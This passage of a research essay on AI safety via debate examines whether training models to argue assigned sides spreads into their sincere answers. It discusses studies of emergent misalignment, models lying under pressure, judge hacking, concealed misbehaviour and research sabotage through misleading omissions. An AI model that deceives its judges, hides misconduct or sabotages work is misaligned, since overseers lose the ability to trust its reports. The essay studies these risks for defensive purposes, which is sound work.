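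The last result is discouraging because the two failures were on the tasks closest to debate, persuading readers and endorsing false claims. The finding on internal states comes from correlations in one family of models, but it is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' observation that behaviour stays more confined when the training prompt moves the model further from its default state. An advocate's prompt should therefore differ as much as possible from an ordinary request.

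Mixing ordinary examples into training doesn't solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a coding format, a model trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues also mixed ordinary instructions into training, so honest answers to everyday questions would not have been enough to show that their debaters were still honest.

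### Playing a part without believing it

Even if bad conduct doesn't spread, a scrupulous advocate could change its mind. After giving enough speeches about the captain's reassuring letter, it might sincerely answer that he didn't know.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran a similar test with historical characters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers in the voice of each of 15 characters, such as Darwin. They then examined claims the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They measured how the model represented each claim using a *truth probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, fine-tuning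 moved these claims up by only 0.05.

The models' behaviour matched the probe results. When the researchers had a model assert one of the false claims and then told it that many experts disagreed, it stood by the claim 14% of the time. In a separate test, it reasoned from such a claim in 35% of follow-up questions. The prompt naming the character was present throughout, so the model usually gave up the character's false belief while still in the role. A model with emergent misalignment, by comparison, defended false statements 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. For that model, the probe moved by 0.28 on the most affected topics.

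A more thorough method of character training gave a less reassuring result. The model was first trained to prefer in-character answers to its own ordinary ones, then trained on descriptions of itself written as the character. It then defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe moved by 0.12. The model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

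Debate training could resemble either method. Arnesen and his co-authors compared two speeches for the same side, so their training never taught the debater to prefer "no" to its own answer. But when a critic loses reward for conceding, training does push it away from what it would otherwise say. Self-description may be a separate danger. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that this training affected how confident models said they were and whether they stopped after being told they were wrong. A ban on vouching, such as "I am certain he did not know", might therefore protect the advocate's beliefs as well as the judge's.

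Even without advocacy training, current models seem able to argue a side and keep their own view. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), six models argued either side of contested questions at full strength, with no measurable trace of the side they favoured. When giving advice instead, one model followed the user's politics almost perfectly, yet a probe of its internal activity could still identify the side the model itself took with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. So a model can retain a view internally even when its words show no sign of it. These results don't show whether the view would also survive months of reward for arguing otherwise.

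### Self-persuasion in people and models

Arguing an assigned side can change what people sincerely believe. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports field experiments at international debating competitions. Debaters' factual beliefs moved towards their assigned side, even when accurate answers earned them money, and so did their attitudes and confidence. The shift appeared before the debate began, and hearing the other side did not bring the two teams' views back together. The organisers assigned sides at random, so the assignment itself must have caused the difference.

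This counts against Johnson's view, at least over a single afternoon. One explanation is that people preparing a case collect arguments for one side, then judge the question by the arguments that come to mind. A language model preparing a speech for "no" might do the same within a conversation, since its earlier words are part of the input for what it writes next. It is less clear why the effect would carry into a new conversation unless training changed the model's weights.

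Lehr and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked for its own assessment of him. The assessment shifted towards the position the essay had argued, and shifted further when the prompt had given the model an apparent choice of which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues compared this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to bring their attitudes into line with what they have freely done.

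The comparison is doubtful. GPT-4o's weights stayed the same, so the essay could influence the assessment only as text in the same conversation. A model trained to continue text consistently may follow a hostile essay with a hostile rating even if it holds no attitude. The effect of choice is harder to dismiss, but GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of writing in which people stand by their choices, and it may have reproduced that pattern. In either case, the experiment did not test the effects of training.

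Conversation alone, without further training, can greatly change a model's stated beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4 showed a 27.2% shift on political issues after reading texts from the opposing side. Asking a debater for its real opinion at the end of a debate therefore measures the effects of the transcript as well as those of the training.

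### What a proper test would need

A sound experiment would train copies of one model in different ways and ask each copy the same questions before and after training. It would need at least one control, because any long reinforcement learning run might make a model less accurate or more assertive.

| Version | Training |
|---|---|
| Advocate | Argues randomly assigned sides against an opponent, with the judge's verdict as the reward |
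| Non-adversarial control | Writes equally many arguments of the same length about the same documents, setting out the evidence for each answer, with no opponent and no verdict to win |
| Sincere debater | Competes for verdicts but argues only for the answer it gave beforehand |

Suppose the advocate's plain answers fall from 90% correct to 84%, and the control's fall from 90% to 88%. The extra four-point drop is the effect of adversarial training beyond that of practice at argument. If the third version, the sincere debater, does as badly as the advocate, then competition caused the extra drop, and letting models choose their sides won't help.

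Measuring accuracy is not enough, however, because an advocate that wrongly answers "he did not know" may have come to believe it, or may be saying something it would contradict elsewhere. To tell these apart, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that first elicits what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else and checks for a contradiction. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many leading models lied readily under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes it as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories. In one category, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, so nobody needs to ask what the model believes about them. The contents of the captain's log are facts of that kind, but a tester would have to ask the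 model separately what it believes about the captain's state of mind.

MASK can't be applied directly to debate speeches, because it would count arguing an assigned side as lying. The pressure to lie has to come from outside the debate. For example, a user could say that she is the captain's granddaughter and hopes he was innocent. If the model tells her "he did not know" but answers "he knew" to several neutral versions of the question, it has lied to her. If it now answers "he did not know" every time, its belief has changed. The questions should also include equal numbers of true and false statements, so that a general tendency to agree isn't mistaken for a loss of honesty.

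Random assignment lets a developer measure self-persuasion directly, as it did for researchers studying human debaters. The developer could take 2,000 disputed questions and have the model argue only "yes" on a randomly chosen half and only "no" on the rest throughout training. Ordinary self-play would hide the effect because the model argues both sides of each question. If the trained model sincerely answers "no" to 46% of the questions on which it argued "no" and to 40% of the others, arguing has changed its beliefs. With 1,000 questions in each group, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about four points.

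The researchers should also question the model in different contexts. Asking in a new conversation shows how the model will answer users. Asking in a new conversation under a prompt laid out like the debate prompt, but with no side to argue, would reveal the kind of hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. Interrupting a debate to ask shows whether the judge can get a sincere answer. The researchers should interrupt the untrained model in the same way, because a long transcript can change its answers too. For some questions, they could also use Sturgeon and colleagues' methods, challenging the model's answer and checking whether it reasons from that answer later.

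A critic always argues that the solution is wrong, so training might make it more inclined to reject solutions in general, rather than give it a false belief about any particular problem. To check for this, its developers could also show it equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, with no opponent or judge, and ask which are correct. If it rejects more of the correct ones than it did before training, and the control doesn't, the habit of arguing against solutions has carried over into its sincere answers.

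## Can debate avoid training the answering model to defend falsehoods?

Never training a model in advocacy is the surest way to keep advocacy out of its sincere answers. *AI safety via debate* has a passage headed "No one is forced to lie", and the researchers who ran the Qwen experiment treat this as a principle that assigned sides violate. The passage requires that players choose what to argue for and that no player is rewarded for fooling the judge. A debate format can let players choose their sides and still reward them for fooling the judge.

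Even a debater that chooses its own answer is committed to it once it has spoken. In the 2018 game, a player who switches answers partway through concedes defeat. Suppose the proposer says that the captain did not know, then rereads the log and finds the repair request. It can now win only by defending its mistake, just as if it had been assigned that side.

*AI safety via debate* contains two ideas that would help. Judges could reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, which gives an unsure answering model an alternative to guessing. Or each turn could belong to a separate agent with its own reward, so that the agent speaking on turn seven has no reason to defend a lie its side told on turn two. The second idea would require the judge to score individual statements, which may be much harder than picking a winner, just as an amateur can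 tell who won a game of Go but not which moves lost it.

### Letting the model choose its answer

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared assigned sides with two formats in which a model picks its own side. In *open consultancy*, a single consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In *open debate*, one debater, the protagonist, picks an answer, and the antagonist has to argue for the other answer. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

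For this comparison, the researchers reused existing debates with assigned sides and labelled as protagonist whichever copy defended the answer the model gave when asked directly. They trained no debaters, so the results show how judges react to a model's preferred answer, not what a model learns when it can choose which answer to defend.

Judges sided with a consultant's choice at least as often as with a protagonist's. They noticed wrong choices far more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but did somewhat better in open consultancy when the choice was right. Open consultancy also produced higher overall accuracy on questions about an article the judge could not read.

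Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a judge is for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses the right answer 84% of the time. After consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and is correct in 79% of cases. After open debate, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, and is correct in 76%. The judge is slightly less accurate after debate, but a right answer's advantage over a wrong one grows from 10 points to 35, so training would favour right answers much more strongly.

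Open debate does less for the debaters' honesty. The protagonist never has to defend an answer it rejects, but the antagonist always argues against the answer its own model would give. The protagonist chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images, so the antagonist defended a falsehood at the same rates, compared with half the time under random assignment.

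In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which side to argue, but a reward for persuasion can still influence that choice. If the best case for "he did not know" would convince the judge 60% of the time and the best case for "he knew" only 55%, training pushes the consultant towards "he did not know", even though it is false. Carro and colleagues' models changed sides to suit the judge when they had information about the judge's character, without any training to do so.

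### When free debaters agree

A fully free format would let both debaters choose which answer to defend, and Kenton and colleagues suggested trying this in 2024. The Qwen team did, and found that the two debaters often presented essentially the same solution. In those cases they agreed if the rules allowed it, and otherwise argued over superficial details.

When debaters choose their own sides, their agreement does harm mainly when they are both wrong. Suppose that two copies of a model answer independently. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, the copies give different verdicts in 18% of debates and are both wrong in 1%. If it gets the question right only 10% of the time, they still differ in 18% of debates, but are both wrong in 81%. So the debaters rarely disagree on questions where the model is confidently mistaken, even though the judge most needs an objection there. If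 the judge must still name a winner, the reward goes to whichever debater presents the same mistake better. Allowing draws may not solve this. Kenton and colleagues tried it in preliminary runs for their 2026 training experiment, and it did no better than training without an opponent.

Both teams trained a proposer and a critic instead. This guarantees a dispute, but the critic is rewarded only for opposing the proposal, so it again has an assigned side, which is false whenever the proposal is correct. Rewarding the critic for a correct verdict would remove the assigned side, but the developer would need to know the correct verdict already, which would make the debate unnecessary.

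### An opponent who states probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's role. A *prover* answers the question and breaks its answer into smaller claims. The opponent, called the *estimator*, only assigns probabilities to those claims and never argues.

Prover-estimator debate is designed to deal with *obfuscated arguments*, which contain an error that neither debater can find. For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still call the number prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters can tell from the test that at least one claim is false, but finding it could take more time than either has. An ordinary critic has to pick a range and say it contains a factor without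 evidence, which is a bluff even though the critic is right that the number is not prime. An estimator facing ten ranges can instead report a 10% chance that each claim is false, which is about all its evidence supports.

The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
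3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and the prover gains if they bear out its verdict on the earlier figure.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue, and the process repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's figures.

The stakes grow in each round by a factor of ρ, which measures how fragile the prover's arguments are. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion should change with probability at most ρ · ε. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4.

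The estimator still has a small incentive to lie, because the prover's opening payment depends on how much probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the captain knew, the prover says so, and the estimator privately agrees but reports 50% instead of 100%. If ρ is 4 and the maximum opening payment is 1, this reduces the estimator's loss by 0.5. The prover can then challenge the 50% as too low in a round with four times the stakes. If the estimator's figures for the subclaims imply that the captain knew, it loses 2. If it understates those too, it only postpones the loss to a later round with higher stakes. The estimator therefore has an assigned side for one move, but lying for that side leads to a larger loss in later rounds.

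An honest prover is guaranteed a positive reward, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subquestion correctly and find a way of breaking down the problem that is stable in the sense measured by ρ. The guarantee against a dishonest prover does not need stability. For any fixed prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without vastly more computing power. But the required computation grows with q · 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies it by about 65,000, so arguments must use few subclaims at each step.

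Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised their main theorem in July 2026 after finding an error in the original definition of stability. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately.

### An opponent who only checks

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) ask even less of the opponent. The first player breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second player calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in them. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the first player loses at once. Otherwise, the second player draws a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge it directly.

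Suppose the first player claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and that a majority would settle the matter. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the conclusion, so checking one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the first player claims only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and the second player can reject the argument as too sensitive to error.

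The second player never has to say that anything is false, or even know whether it is. An ordinary program could in principle do the calculation and make the draw, so no model would have to be trained as an opponent and there would be no advocate whose habits could spread.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the second player contributes | Probabilities for the subclaims | A sensitivity check and a random draw |
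| Who picks the subclaim to pursue | The prover | The second player |
| What honest play achieves | The best result for a prover that moves first against an estimator fitted to it | The best result for each player, whatever the other does |
| Where wrong answers lose out | On average over many questions | On every individual question |
| What the first player needs | Correct answers to all subquestions and a stable breakdown | The same |
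| What the human must do | Judge the final subclaim correctly | The same |

In the newer protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. However, with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels of subclaims, one debate could have as little as a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Running the debate 191 times raises that to at least 95% and takes far less work than checking all 970,299 final claims in a tree with 99 branches at each step. But if a developer runs only one debate per answer, a false answer could win up to 63 times in 64, and reinforcement learning would get little useful signal.

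The guarantee also doesn't cover truths that rest on delicate arguments. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, which makes it true. A first player that reports the count honestly loses because its argument is too sensitive. If it claims 66 supporting papers instead, it passes the sensitivity check, and a random draw exposes one of its 16 lies only 24% of the time. The rules here reward lying in support of a true answer. The captain's case could easily be like this, since the conclusion that he knew may depend on one repair request and on his having read it, so that even one false step would overturn it.

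Neither protocol ensures that training will find the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on a prover-estimator game with long texts and checkable answers. The models consistently learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards in equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn. They describe an estimator evaluating competing provers, whereas the theoretical protocol has a single prover playing against the estimator. The result may therefore not carry over completely, but it is discouraging and remains the most direct evidence on training.

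In both protocols, the first player must also stick to its opening answer. While it is still learning, it will sometimes answer wrongly and then practise defending the mistake.

### Keeping the advocate out of the deployed model

A developer who keeps an ordinary critic can try to separate it from the model that answers users. The simplest way is to deploy only the proposer's opening answer, but if the proposer and critic share weights, training on the rest of the debate still affects that answer. *AI safety via debate* also mentions that a deployed model could simulate debates to strengthen its answers, which would bring the critic back into use where users don't see it.

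Separate weights offer more protection because rewarding the critic then doesn't change the proposer. Kenton and colleagues estimate that separate weights would double memory use. They also note that sharing weights may cause the two roles to interfere with each other's learning, so separation might help with accuracy as well as honesty. To save memory, each role could have its own small set of added weights on top of a common frozen model, with the critic's set removed before deployment.

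Giving the debaters separate weights has drawbacks besides using more memory. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be equally strong, which is easy with shared weights, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They also proposed letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover. That activity may be harder to interpret if the two models were trained separately. Separate weights also do not stop a proposer from learning to defend its own wrong answers if it is allowed a rebuttal.

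### Leaving the critic untrained

A critic that is never trained can be prompted to concede when it finds no flaw, and no reward will teach it to bluff instead. It is unclear whether such a critic can still keep the proposer honest.

The two groups that tested this disagree on whether a fixed critic helps. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from adding one. Arcadia Alignment found that adding one reduced judge hacking on programming problems and formal proofs, so the proposer won less often but was right more often. Arcadia also compared the fixed critic with an optimised one and found little difference.

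The most likely explanation is that the groups optimized the proposer to different degrees. Arcadia chose the most successful of up to 20 sampled answers to each question, so a trick could win only if one of those samples contained it. Reinforcement learning can instead find a trick that works on nearly every question and train the proposer to use it regularly, while a frozen critic never learns to expose it. Arcadia lists this among the limits of its method.

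The judges also differed. Arcadia's judge gave its verdict in a single token without reasoning first, so even a mediocre critique could give it new information. The usual judge in the 2026 training experiment could solve most of the problems itself, so a fixed critic had less to add.

Neither result is strong. Arcadia Alignment needed about 52,500 model calls per question, costing roughly $500, so it could afford few questions. When the proposer had a rebuttal, optimising the critic seemed to help slightly on programming problems, but the effect was within the margin of error. Kenton and colleagues report their finding in one sentence, without figures, and call the runs preliminary. But their experiment is closer to how developers would use debate, so an untrained critic looks safer for light optimisation than for a long training run.

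A developer could compromise by training the critic without rewarding persuasion. Rewarding accuracy in classifying solutions worked fairly well for Kenton and colleagues. The developer could train the critic this way on problems with known answers, freeze it, and use it in debates about other problems, replacing it whenever the proposer learned to evade it. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would work only if the critic's skill carried over to questions without known answers.

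### A truthful report after the performance

A developer could keep the advocacy and separately reward the model for telling the truth about it afterwards. OpenAI tested a similar idea in December 2025 by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after answering, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to misconduct did not reduce the model's reward.

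Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. It therefore concealed or missed about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half the cases, or 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. Training made confessions only modestly more honest.

After the verdict in the captain's debate, the program could prompt the advocate to list its false statements and the evidence it left out. A grader could check the part about the log fairly easily by reading the log. A report of what the advocate believes about the captain is harder to grade. The grader could compare it with the answer the model gave before training, but the model's view might have changed for good reasons.

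To report honestly after the debate, the advocate must also recognise what it has done. The Old Bailey prosecutors increasingly accepted their own inventions as true, so even an honest report from them would have left many out. Training them to recognise fabrications barely reduced their use of forbidden tactics. A report after the debate may therefore preserve a setting in which the model answers truthfully without stopping it from deceiving during the debate.

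The debate reward can't depend on the advocate's report. If the judge read "I invented the log entry" before voting, the advocate would lose the debate by confessing, so it would have a reason to keep quiet. A developer can still use the reports to find out which tricks are becoming more common and then change the rules for later debates.

### What a safety case needs from the deployed model

Buhl and colleagues show how much of this matters when a developer has to argue that a particular system is safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an isolated data centre. The danger is that it sabotages the work, perhaps by reporting false results. Their argument makes four claims:

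1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well is nearly always correct.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low while it is in use.
4. The few errors that remain cannot cause a disaster.

The safety case defines the agent in training as both players in the game, and requires both debaters to be honest when both play their best strategies. It was written for prover-estimator debate, which was meant to meet this requirement. Debate with a critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a correct answer does not meet it, at least if the judge sometimes falls for a bluff. A developer therefore could not substitute an ordinary proposer-critic debate and keep the rest of the argument.

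One could reply that only the proposer's answers matter, because the safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers and users never see the critic. The fourth claim partly supports this reply. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, so they don't rely on the agent having good character. If advocacy made the agent more willing to deceive but left its error rate unchanged, their calculation would not change.

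But the calculation also depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, 0.5% of its actions are bad, and successful sabotage needs 20 bad actions. If errors are independent, the agent makes about five per session and reaches 20 roughly once in three million sessions. If the errors are all concentrated in one session out of 200, the agent makes enough of them in that session for sabotage. Such clusters are more plausible when the agent and the critic share weights. Models trained on bad behaviour under one prompt can behave well in general but badly when a new prompt resembles that one, so an agent that has also trained as a critic might argue dishonestly throughout any session that looks like a debate.

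The safety case also calls for debates about the agent's actions while it is in use, and for further training on the results, so the model keeps practising advocacy for as long as the system runs. A separate "checker" version of the model assesses each finished research paper through repeated debates. If the checker has picked up the same habits as the agent, it may miss the same problems.

Advocates also learn to mislead without saying anything false, which definitions of honesty based on correctness miss. Buhl and colleagues worry that an agent could sabotage research over a long period with statements that are misleading but not technically false. An advocate who quotes the captain's letter but omits the repair request practises this kind of deception. Under the safety case's definition, a research paper could count as honest even if it misled readers by including some experimental results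 and omitting others.

These problems do not rule out sharing weights, but besides measuring the average error rate on ordinary research questions, the developer would need to measure the error rate under prompts that resemble the critic's, test whether errors cluster within sessions, and check whether the agent left out important results. With separate weights or an untrained critic, the developer would still need these tests for the proposer, which may have learned to defend its own mistakes, but the critic's training would be an unlikely cause of any problems in the results.
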